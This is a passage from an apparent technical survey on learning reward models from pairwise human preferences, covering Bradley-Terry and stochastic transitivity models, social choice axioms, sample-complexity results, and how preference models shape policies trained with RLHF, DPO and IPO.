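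*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) illustrates the problem with two people who rate coffee at different temperatures. One likes it iced and the other likes it hot. Because their preferences are strong but opposite, pooling their answers gives probabilities near one half for many pairs, and a model that assumes a single rater captures neither person's taste. The researchers separated the two tastes in this small example without knowing who gave which answer, but the same approach failed in a larger experiment.

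*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no *M-estimator* can reliably learn from anonymous answers how much the reward difference between two responses varies across raters, even for a single pair. M-estimators include most practical learning methods. Two answers from each rater are enough, if the data records that they came from the same person.

A choice probability of 0.6 shows why the second answer helps. Suppose each person answers the same question twice, and the two answers are independent given that person's own probability:

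| Population | Share who choose a both times |
|---|---|
| Everyone chooses a 60% of the time | 36% |
| Half choose a 90% of the time, half 30% | 45% |
| 60% always choose a, 40% always choose b | 60% |

Forced choice adds another ambiguity, because raters who would rather answer "neither" must still pick a response. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) assumes that these raters pick with even odds, which is the most favourable case for learning from forced choices. If their picks were biased in an unknown way, a lack of preference would be even harder to tell apart from a preference for one response.

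### Unanimity, majorities and features

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's rankings into one, and judges methods by the axioms they satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers a to b, the combined ranking places a above b. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority's preferences between pairs form a ranking, the combined ranking is the same, provided the reward model can produce it.

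The reversal example violates majority consistency, but Pareto optimality holds if the scores are unrestricted, people have consistent rankings and all pairs are sampled equally. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to c also prefers a to c, so a does at least as well as b against every other opponent and has more wins overall.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove a version of Pareto optimality that holds under uneven sampling if a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other option. They also prove *monotonicity*, which means an extra answer for a over b never lowers a's score relative to any other option. But the fit violates *separability*, because it can rank a above b on each of two datasets and b above a on the two combined. This can't happen when each dataset samples all pairs equally, because the fit then ranks options by total wins, which add up across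 datasets.

Reward models compute scores from features of the text, though, so the scores can't be set independently. Ge and colleagues consider linear rewards, which are weighted sums of the features, as in a reward model where the developer trains only the last layer. They prove that a linear BTL fit can violate both axioms, even when every rater gives a complete ranking.

This example adapts their construction. Sixty percent of raters rank the options A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, and the other 40 percent rank them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. Raters compare all pairs equally often.

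| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.533 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.511 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.312 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.290 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.018 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, but the model gives C′ the lower reward. C′ has slightly less of feature 1 than C and slightly more of feature 2. The majority's ranking fits weights of 1 on feature 1 and 4 on feature 2, so these raters prefer C′ for having more of feature 2. The minority's ranking fits weights of −1 and 0, so they prefer it for having less of feature 1. The fitted weights, about 0.22 and 0.09, match neither group's reason. Weights of 1 and 4 would have satisfied both axioms, so a suitable linear reward exists, and the failure comes from how the loss combines the comparisons.

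The gap between C and C′ is tiny, and Ge and colleagues' theorem proves only that violations are possible, not that they are common. More data would not remove the violation in the table, because its rewards come from exact choice probabilities rather than a sample. The theorem also covers other convex losses, so replacing the logistic loss with another standard one wouldn't help either.

Ge and colleagues also tried training on the majority's choice for each pair instead of the individual answers. This satisfies majority consistency but violates Pareto optimality, as does any linear method that uses only the majority relation. Their method satisfies both axioms. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It then fills each place, starting from the top, with the available response that beats the most others. *Axiom Satisfiability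 of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes another linear method, which produced fewer violations than linear BTL and can handle data with majority cycles.

The results for linear rewards apply less directly when training changes the whole network, because the features also change. A large network might assign nearly unrestricted scores to responses that raters have compared many times, but it has to rely on features to score all the others.

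### Is the correct order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities, because developers use it to find good responses and any increasing transformation of the true reward identifies the same best response. They therefore propose *order consistency* as the goal of reward modelling and show that BTL is one way to pursue it. Training an ordinary classifier is another. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models.

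This is a good defence against several of the failures found in experiments. In the running example with P(A, C) at 0.7, BTL gets the margins wrong but the order right. It also gets the order right for any table that satisfies SST, including those from Fechner models with a different link, as long as the developer samples all pairs equally often or draws both responses independently from the same language model.

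Without SST or suitable sampling, the fitted model can rank responses in the wrong order. The reversal example satisfies MST, the best-supported condition when options vary in similarity, yet the model still ranks B above A. When only three of the six pairs are compared, the model reverses a 90 percent preference. A classifier that predicts only whether a rater chose a response would also produce the reversal. With equal sampling, it learns each response's overall win rate, which gives the same ranking as the Borda score.

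A developer checking accuracy could easily miss this error. In the reversal example, the fitted order predicts 66.7 percent of answers correctly, compared with 70 percent for the best possible order. A developer who didn't know that 70 percent was the maximum would have no reason to suspect that the top two responses were in the wrong order.

Sun and colleagues also assume that each response has one true value. If raters want different things, there may be no true order. In Condorcet's cycle, every order contradicts a majority, and in the Pell Grant example, the majority's order differs from the order of expected benefit. The developer then has to decide what the scores should represent. Choosing a BTL fit with equal sampling means ranking responses by their Borda scores.

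A reward model that orders responses correctly is sufficient for tasks that depend only on that order, such as picking the best of several responses. The sizes of the reward differences also matter when a developer trains a policy with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

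## What can be inferred under the weaker models, and at what cost in data?

Choice data determine the sizes of reward differences only under strong assumptions, such as those of BTL. Under the weaker models, the data determine these sizes only partly or not at all. These models also differ in how many comparisons they require.

### What exact probabilities reveal

Under BTL, the exact values of all the choice probabilities determine the scores up to an additive constant. In the running example, B's score is 0.77 on a scale where C's is 0 and A's is 1.

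If she assumes a Fechner model but doesn't know the link, she knows only that a higher choice probability means a larger score difference. B beats C more often than A beats B, so B's score is closer to A's than to C's. With A at 1 and C at 0, any score for B between 0.5 and 1 fits some link. Adding more options narrows this range. Suppose B beats a response D with probability 0.65, and D beats C with probability 0.65. Both gaps are larger than the gap between A and B, so that gap is less than a third of the distance from A to C, and B's score is above 2/3. With finely graded options, the ranges shrink to single values, which is why Debreu's scores are unique except for their zero point and unit.

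Under SST or WST, exact probabilities determine only the order of the scores. B's score could be anywhere between 0 and 1, because any increasing transformation of the scores fits the table equally well. SST has an advantage over WST only when some probabilities are missing or uncertain.

MST also determines the order, and He and Natenzon show that it gives some information about the distances between options in their moderate utility model. If P(A, C) is 0.7 in the running example, B beats C more often than A does, although A has the larger lead over C. In this model, that is possible only if B and C are closer together than A and C. The distance between A and B remains uncertain because it depends on the score gaps. With the equal gaps used earlier, it is slightly longer than the distance between A and C. If A's lead over B is only half of B's lead over C, the distance between A and B is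 shorter, at 1.23 compared with 1.77 in units of B's lead over C. In the lottery and frog call data, the distances that He and Natenzon infer agree with how similar the options are in their measured attributes.

A linear-order mixture may not provide an overall order of the options, as Condorcet's population shows, but it does provide information about the shares of people who hold particular rankings. In the running example, if P(A, C) is 0.7, between 40 and 60 percent of people must have the ranking A, B, C, and the choice probabilities cannot narrow this range further.

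### Estimating the whole table

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, study how well any method can estimate all the probabilities from one answer for each pair of m options. They measure error by the average squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities. Under SST, the best method's worst-case error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, with an extra factor of at most log² m. BTL has the same rate without the logarithmic factor, so the much weaker assumption increases the error surprisingly little.

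The error can shrink even though each pair has only one answer, because SST lets the researcher pool answers from different pairs. Suppose the m options form two equal halves. Options within a half are even with each other, and every option in the upper half beats every option in the lower half. Under SST, two options that are even must have the same chance against every opponent, so every upper option has the same probability of beating every lower option. The researcher can therefore use all m²/4 answers between the halves to estimate that one probability.

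Under MST, each of those probabilities could be any number above one half, so just over half of all pairs would each have their own unknown probability and only one answer from which to estimate it. Shah and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, assuming MST or WST allows hardly better estimates than assuming nothing. Collecting more answers for each pair would help, but just as much without either assumption.

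A BTL fit can have an error that no amount of data removes. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and rank in the same order for comfort. A buyer always picks the more economical car when the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre and otherwise chooses based on comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. Any Fechner model then requires car 1 to beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8 and car 2 beats car 4 with probability 1. In simulations with larger tables of this kind, the error of a fitted Thurstone model stayed above a fixed level as the number of options grew, while the error of a method designed for SST approached zero.

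The optimal method for SST is impractical, however, because it searches every possible order of the options to find the SST table closest to the answers, and 20 options already have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm for it exists. They study a quicker method called singular value thresholding, which splits the table of answers into a sum of simple patterns and discards the weak ones as noise. An earlier result by Chatterjee, quoted by Makhijani and Ugander, bounds the error under SST by a multiple of m^(−1/3), where m is the number of options. Shah and colleagues improved this to about m^(−1/2). In 2018, Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright found a fast algorithm whose error shrinks like m^(−3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. With 16 times as many options, the error would fall by a factor of about 4 with thresholding, 8 with the 2018 algorithm and 16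 with the exhaustive search.

These rates assume that raters have compared every pair, or a random selection of pairs. If the set of compared pairs (the design) is fixed, the difference between BTL and SST is much larger. In the running example, unlimited answers about A–B and B–C determine P(A, C) exactly under BTL, but under SST they only narrow it to between 0.8 and 1. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) proves that for most designs used in practice, no method can reliably estimate the table under SST if the options could occupy any positions in the design. Assigning the options to positions at random makes reliable estimation possible, with an error that depends only on how many opponents each option has.

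### Ranking by counting wins

A researcher who needs only the order can count each option's wins and rank the options by their totals. Shah and Wainwright analyse this method for data in which every pair has the same chance of being compared. An option's expected number of wins then increases with its Borda score, so counting recovers the Borda ranking without any transitivity condition. Under SST, the Borda ranking is also the majority's ranking.

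To identify the top k options, the method needs a sufficient gap between the Borda scores of the options in places k and k + 1. Suppose each option takes part in about N comparisons. Shah and Wainwright prove that counting almost always succeeds if the gap is at least

8 · √(ln m / N)

If the gap is at most one seventh of √(ln m / N), every method has at least a 1/7 chance of failing on some table, even if the researcher knows that the table fits BTL. That knowledge therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed to find the order by at most a constant factor.

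The constant could still be large. For 100 options and a gap of 0.1, the first formula requires about 29,500 comparisons per option, while the second rules out success only with about nine or fewer. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much data to collect, although it does show how the amount needed grows.

Estimating BTL scores is also data-efficient when the pairs are chosen at random. *Rank Centrality* (2012) describes an algorithm that estimates the scores from nearly the smallest possible number of comparisons, though its accuracy depends heavily on which pairs raters compare.

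Under WST or MST, counting can reverse a majority, just as a BTL fit can. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) assumes only WST and looks for the order that agrees with the most answers. In the earlier example of a reversal, that is the majority's order, so this method finds it if it has enough data. As the number of options grows, the share of pairs in the wrong order approaches zero, even if many pairs have no answers. But a ranking can have almost every pair in the right order and still put the wrong option first.

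### Finding the best option

A researcher who needs only one good option can make fewer comparisons by using earlier answers to choose the next pair. *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) analyses this approach. The task is to find, with high probability, an option that no other option beats with probability above 0.5 plus a chosen tolerance. A tolerance of 0.05, for example, puts the limit at 0.55.

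Some of their results add a *stochastic triangle inequality* to SST. If a beats b and b beats c, it requires that

P(a, c) − 1/2 ≤ [P(a, b) − 1/2] + [P(b, c) − 1/2]

This condition sets an upper limit on P(a, c), whereas the triangle inequality for linear-order mixtures sets a lower limit. In the running example, the upper limit is 0.9. SST requires P(A, C) to be at least 0.8, so the two conditions together leave a narrow range around BTL's 0.857. Every BTL table satisfies both conditions.

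The table shows how the number of comparisons grows with the number of options m, for a fixed tolerance:

| Assumption | Finding a near-best option | Ranking all the options |
|---|---|---|
| WST | m² | m² |
| MST | m | m² |
| SST | m | m² |
| SST and the stochastic triangle inequality | m | m log m |
| None, if the goal is the highest Borda score or the Borda ranking | m | m log m |

The results for SST alone and for Borda scores come from Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues (2017). Ranking under WST or MST can't be easier than under SST, because both are weaker assumptions. According to *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017), finding the best item and ranking all the items also both require about m² comparisons if the probabilities can take any values.

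WST is hardly more useful than no assumption because it allows a strong preference to be confined to a single pair. Suppose 1,000 options have a strict order, and each beats the next one down with probability 0.9 but every option further down with probability only 0.5001. These probabilities satisfy WST. The top option is the only acceptable choice, since every other option loses heavily to the one just above it. But that heavy loss appears only in comparisons with that one opponent, which could be any of the 999 others. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are informative. MST rules out these probabilities because it requires the first option to beat the third with probability at least 0.9.

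MST also makes it possible to search in a single pass. The search keeps one option as the champion, compares it with each of the others in turn, and replaces it whenever a challenger beats it with probability at least 0.55. If X fails to replace A and B later does, X doesn't need to be compared with B. B beats A with probability at least 0.55, so if X beat B that often, MST would imply that X also beats A that often, which the earlier comparison ruled out. The same argument applies to every later champion. Under WST, X beating B would imply only that X beats A at least half the time, which is consistent with X's failure to replace A, so each new champion would have to be compared with all the earlier options.

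The single pass requires m − 1 pairings, each with enough answers to tell whether the probability is above 0.55. A better algorithm can keep the total number of answers proportional to m, even when the chance of a mistake could accumulate over many pairings. MST therefore helps in finding a good option, although it hardly helps in estimating the table.

Ranking all the options still takes many comparisons under SST. Suppose every pair is almost even, except that the top option beats the bottom one 90 percent of the time. SST allows this because the pair furthest apart in the ranking may have the highest win probability. Finding an acceptable choice is easy, since any option except the bottom one qualifies, but a correct ranking must put the top option above the bottom one, so the researcher has to find that one pair among all the others. The stochastic triangle inequality excludes this case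 because it requires a large difference between two options to show up in comparisons with the options between them.

Borda scores require fewer comparisons to estimate because each comparison of an option with a random opponent is a direct sample of its score, and no single pair affects the score much. But the option with the highest Borda score may lose to another option by more than the tolerance.

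A stricter tolerance also requires more comparisons. *Maxing, Ranking and Preference Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, presents a knockout tournament for tables that satisfy SST and the stochastic triangle inequality. The number of comparisons it needs is proportional to m divided by the square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance quadruples that number.

### Responses that nobody has compared

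These results apply most directly to leaderboards, which compare the same systems repeatedly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), for instance, ranks a fixed set of chatbots with models that satisfy SST.

The results also apply when a developer wants the best of a fixed batch of responses to one prompt. For 64 responses, a single pass takes 63 pairings, whereas WST could require all 2,016. But distinguishing a probability of 0.55 from 0.5 takes about 400 answers per pairing, so even the single pass would need about 25,000 answers for one prompt. A developer could use a language model as the judge, but would then learn the judge's preferences instead of people's.

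Data for training reward models are too sparse for any of these guarantees. Results about how error shrinks as m grows don't help when most prompts have only two responses. Treating all the responses as one large set doesn't help either, because each still has only one comparison. In Shah and Wainwright's random design, even (ln m)/2 comparisons per option would be too few, because at least √m options would, on average, have no comparisons. With 10,000 responses, for example, 4.6 comparisons per response would leave about 100 responses with none.

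Transitivity doesn't restrict where a new response X ranks if nobody has compared it with anything. If a table satisfies SST, it will still satisfy SST after a researcher adds X as an exact copy of any existing response. BTL doesn't restrict X's rank either, because X can have any score.

The models differ once raters have compared X with something. Suppose they choose X over B with probability 0.7, and P(A, B), P(B, C) and P(A, C) are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.857:

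| Model | P(X, A) | P(X, C) |
|---|---|---|
| BTL | 0.609 | 0.903 |
| SST | above 0.5, at most 0.7 | at least 0.857 |
| MST | at least 0.4 | at least 0.7 |
| WST | any value | above 0.5 |

Under BTL, a single known probability determines all the others. Under SST, we can infer that X ranks above A because X does better against B, but we can't infer this under MST or WST. All four rows assume that the probability is exactly 0.7, but a single answer is compatible with any probability above zero.

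Makhijani and Ugander point out that if every pair has its own probability and no transitivity condition applies, data on some pairs provide no basis for predicting the others. To predict them, a model needs parameters that several pairs share. BTL has a parameter for each option, but it still can't predict preferences involving a new option. A reward model instead attaches parameters to features that a network computes from the text, and new responses share these features with old ones. If the reward is a weighted sum of 1,000 fixed features, training has to determine 1,000 weights, however many responses raters have compared.

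This kind of generalization doesn't depend on transitivity, since a network that reads both responses can also apply what it has learned about features to new pairs, even if its predictions form majority cycles. Lee and Chen show that limiting complexity can replace transitivity for a fixed set of options, too. They assume that a few patterns explain most of the log-odds table, and prove that their method's average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons per option. This is the best possible rate under their assumption. Under SST, with one answer for every pair, the optimal rate is close to 1/N. Allowing cycles in this way therefore requires more data, but far less than estimating every pair separately.

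Allowing cycles can also make a model harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that if a model describes each option by a list of numbers and can produce majority cycles, its log-likelihood can't be concave. Concavity guarantees that an algorithm that keeps improving the fit won't get stuck at an inferior solution. Lee and Chen avoid the problem by estimating the log-odds table directly. Losing concavity matters less for reward models, because training a whole neural network lacks the guarantee even with the Bradley-Terry loss.

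Features could also help a developer estimate the distances in a moderate utility model, because a network could compute the distance between two responses from their features. He and Natenzon note that the right way to calculate distances from measured attributes must be determined empirically for each application.

The prediction for a new response depends on the assumption that raters will judge it by the features that explained their earlier choices. If raters preferred longer answers because those answers contained more information, a network could learn to reward length. It would then give a high score to a long response that repeats itself, and the score would be wrong even if the raters' preferences fit BTL perfectly.

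## How does the preference model shape the trained policy?

A reward model affects users through the policy that a developer trains on it. The standard training objective favours responses with high rewards and penalizes the policy for departing from a reference model, usually the language model from which training started:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy produces response y to a given prompt, and the sum is over all possible responses. KL(π, π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ π(y) · ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)], which is zero when the policy matches the reference model and positive otherwise. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

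### The best policy under a penalty

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Dividing J by β and collecting the logarithms gives

J(π)/β = Σ π(y) · ln [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)] = ln Z − KL(π, π*)

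The policy has no effect on ln Z, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximum.

For any two responses, the solution implies that

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Under BTL, exp(r(a) − r(b)) equals the raters' odds of choosing a over b. With β = 1, training therefore multiplies the reference model's ratio of a's probability to b's by those odds, and with β = 0.5 it multiplies the ratio by their square. In the running example, the weights of A, B and C are 6, 4 and 1. If the reference model produces each response a third of the time, the trained policy produces them with probabilities 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09 when β is 1, and 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02 when β is 0.5.

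The solution depends on the sizes of the score differences, which a ranking alone does not determine. If a developer assumes only SST, B's score could be anywhere between C's and A's. Even with A's lead over C fixed at 1.792 and β at 1, B's share could be anything from 0.125 to 0.46. Under SST, as under WST, the developer can infer only that training multiplies A's probability by at least as large a factor as B's, and B's by at least as large a factor as C's.

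A fixed link function determines the sizes of the score differences, but different links give different sizes. With Thurstone's normal link and β = 1, the probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 lead to shares of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. Most of the difference from the logistic shares comes from units, because lowering β to 0.6 brings the shares back to 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09. But no change of units makes the links agree for strong preferences. A choice probability of 0.9999 implies twice the score difference that a probability of 0.99 does under the logistic link, but only 1.6 times the difference under the normal link.

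Raters could also give direct information about the size of reward differences. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. If a rater prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, then r(A) − r(B) should exceed r(C) − r(D). The two pairs can belong to different prompts, so the answers can also relate reward differences across prompts, which ordinary comparisons don't do.

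They built this information into a training method and tested it on Llama-3.2-3b, a small language model. Their most accurate version predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points better than the nearest alternative. The improvement came from weak preferences. That version was less accurate on strong ones, and another version estimated preference strengths better. The strength labels came from scores that language models had assigned, so the test doesn't show how reliably people can compare the strengths of their preferences.

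### A reversed majority in the policy

In the earlier reversal example, 55 percent of raters' choices favour A over B, but the BTL fit gives B the highest score. With a uniform reference model, the policy inherits the error, and a smaller penalty makes it worse:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

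As β shrinks, A's share first rises slightly, because the policy moves away from C, and then shifts almost entirely to B. The fitted model's prediction that B beats A in 59 percent of choices is only modestly wrong, but at β = 0.1 the policy produces B more than 40 times as often as A.

Raheja and Pochhi discuss a related problem called preference collapse. Without a penalty, the best policy always produces the response with the highest reward, so it ignores minority preferences even if the reward model is correct. Here, the policy collapses onto a response even though a majority prefers A to it.

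### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi set out the derivation. Solving the formula for the best policy for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Substituting the difference into BTL gives the DPO loss:

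Loss = −Σ ln σ(β · ln [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β · ln [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with β · ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)] in place of the reward, so DPO still assigns each response one score and assumes a logistic link.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage method have the same best policy even when the raters' preferences don't fit BTL. Each reward function corresponds to a policy with the same loss, so the reward function that minimizes the loss corresponds to the policy that minimizes it. In the reversal example, DPO with β = 1 therefore also ends at 0.36, 0.52 and 0.12. The proof assumes a finite set of responses, a policy that can represent any distribution over them, and a loss that reaches its minimum at finite scores.

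The two methods can differ in practice. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas reinforcement learning generates new ones during training. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Song and colleagues that methods like DPO need data covering the responses of every possible policy, while reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy's responses. DPO's implicit reward is also poorly calibrated for responses that the reference model rarely produces. More data would help with both problems but would not correct the reversal.

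### When a preference is nearly certain

When raters always choose y over y′, the fitted score difference grows without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the probability of y′ then falls to zero however large β is, so the penalty stops working.

Raising a choice probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the score difference, about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. A tiny change in how often raters agree can therefore have a large effect on the policy, even when their agreement is not unanimous.

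Small samples make preferences look more certain than they are. If each rater has a 0.8 probability of preferring one response to another, three raters will all choose the same response about half the time. With one label per pair, the observed share is always 0 or 1. If the pairs shared no responses and the policy were completely flexible, DPO would therefore drive the probability of every rejected response towards zero.

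Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three options and one comparison of each pair. The first option beat both others, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO's policy always chose the first option, whatever the value of β. This small simulation involved no language model, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real training.

Developers usually regularize a separate reward model, which offers some protection by keeping its scores finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the resulting underfitting helps keep the RLHF policy close to the reference model. Developers who use DPO can stop training early, but then the policy depends on when they stop as well as on β.

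### Replacing log-odds with win rates

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses an average choice probability as the reward:

r(y) = Σ μ(y′) · P(y, y′), summed over all responses y′

μ(y′) is the probability of drawing y′ as an opponent. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the same reward with opponents from the reference model. A win rate is always between 0 and 1, so the penalty remains effective even when preferences are certain. The reward also needs no link function and exists for any table of choice probabilities, including one with a majority cycle.

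The optimal policy has the same form as before. Suppose raters always choose y over y′, and the opponent distribution and reference policy are both uniform over these two responses. If a response drawn against itself counts as half a win, y has a win rate of 3/4 and y′ has a win rate of 1/4. The policy therefore produces y with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.99 for β = 0.1, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.51 for β = 10. Under DPO, the probability would be 1 for all three values of β.

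IPO doesn't need a reward model either. It adjusts the policy to minimize

(ln [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − ln [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] − 1/(2β))²

averaged over the comparisons. DPO's loss always falls when the gap between the two logarithms grows, but IPO's rises once the gap passes 1/(2β). The derivation requires the developer to draw both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution.

Removing BTL does not remove the reversal, because IPO also averages over opponents. With uniform comparisons, the win rates in the reversal example are 0.550 for A, 0.633 for B and 0.317 for C. The policy for a uniform reference model then favours B at every β:

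| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.378 | 0.275 |
| 0.25 | 0.359 | 0.500 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.677 | 0.029 |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.000 |

IPO's policy for β = 0.25 is close to DPO's policy for β = 1. This is because the logistic function is nearly a straight line with slope 1/4 where its value is near one half, a fact Koriyama and Liang use. When preferences are weak and fit BTL, a score difference of 0.4 therefore changes a win rate by about 0.1, and dividing β by four compensates for the factor of 1/4. IPO and DPO differ mainly in how they treat strong preferences.

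As with a BTL fit, the reversal disappears if C is rare enough among the opponents. SST would rule it out for any mix of opponents. In Condorcet's cycle with uniform opponents, every win rate is one half, so the policy stays at the reference model.

### Sensitivity to strong preferences

Strong preferences also make predictions about other pairs fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how much a predicted probability changes when another probability changes slightly. For a Fechner model with link F, the prediction for a and b from their comparisons with c is

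P(a, b) = F(F⁻¹(P(a, c)) + F⁻¹(P(c, b)))

The prediction can change faster than P(a, c) by an arbitrarily large factor as P(a, c) approaches 0 or 1. The proof assumes that the link function increases strictly and smoothly from 0 to 1 and treats the two options symmetrically, so it covers Thurstone's normal link as well as BTL.

In one of their examples, P(a, c) is 0.99 and P(c, b) is 0.02, so both a and b almost always beat c. BTL then predicts 0.67 for a over b. If training puts P(a, c) at 0.9801 instead, the prediction falls to 0.50, and if training puts it at 0.9999, the prediction rises to 0.995. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the last value, but their formula gives 0.995.)

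Few datasets could distinguish these cases. If the true P(a, c) were 0.9801, 50 raters would all choose a over c about 37 percent of the time. SST supports a weaker conclusion from 0.99 and 0.02, namely that P(a, b) is above 0.5 and at most 0.99.

A small change in a preference probability can cause a large change in the policy. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference model, the policy would produce responses a and b about equally often when P(a, c) is 0.9801, but it would produce response a more than 41,000 times as often as response b when P(a, c) is 0.9999.

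The sensitive region is small if all combinations of P(a, c) and P(c, b) are equally common. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, P(a, b) changes more than twice as fast as P(a, c) in 7.4 percent of combinations and more than ten times as fast in 0.3 percent. Real comparisons could fall in the region more often, particularly if they are between good responses and clearly bad ones.

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the effect by training the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99 percent of their comparisons. The second beat the third in 0 to 100 percent of theirs, depending on the dataset, and no comparison paired the first with the third. Under BTL, the first animal's predicted probability of beating the third jumps from 0 to 0.84 when the second animal's share against the third rises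 from 0 to 5 percent.

The trained models switched abruptly from almost never choosing the first animal over the third to almost always choosing it, but some switches occurred outside the region where the theory predicts them. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training may be responsible. Each pair of animals also appeared in a separate question, so the formula alone didn't connect the answers, and any transfer between them depended on how the network generalized.

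They conclude that developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken strong preferences during training. Asking raters to rank three or more responses would reduce the sensitivity, but the data would cost more to collect.

### How much average utility can the policy lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of these methods to a population whose members want different things. Each user i assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses between responses according to an individual BTL model:

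Pᵢ(a, b) = σ(κ · [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)])

A larger κ makes choices follow utilities more consistently. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility a permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method does as well as the best permitted policy in every population.

The analysis covers one prompt with a finite set of responses, a policy that can represent any distribution, and a number of users that grows without limit. It also assumes that utilities are comparable between people, so that averaging them makes sense.

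Some distortion is unavoidable, because choices reveal too little about how strongly people feel. Suppose κ is 5, and 20 percent of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 percent value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but their choice probability is only about four times as far from one half, because the logistic curve flattens. Overall, users choose a over any other response almost exactly half the time, even though a's average utility is 0.20 and each other response's is 0.08.

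Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that, with one answer per user and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

This bound is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope from zero to κ. If each user gives several answers, a method could in principle do better by using the connections between them. But the bound still holds for any method that gives a response at most an equal share of the probability when that response loses to each of the others by a majority. These methods include RLHF and DPO, which have equal distortion in this analysis.

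When the developer sets no limit on departures from the reference model, RLHF always produces the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then at most D(κ)²:

| κ | Minimum for any method with one answer per user | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for RLHF lies between these values. For large κ, it is at least about κ, or twice the unavoidable minimum.

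A limit on departures can make the worst case much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in κ. The following population, adapted from Gölz and colleagues' proof, shows how this happens when κ is 5:

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

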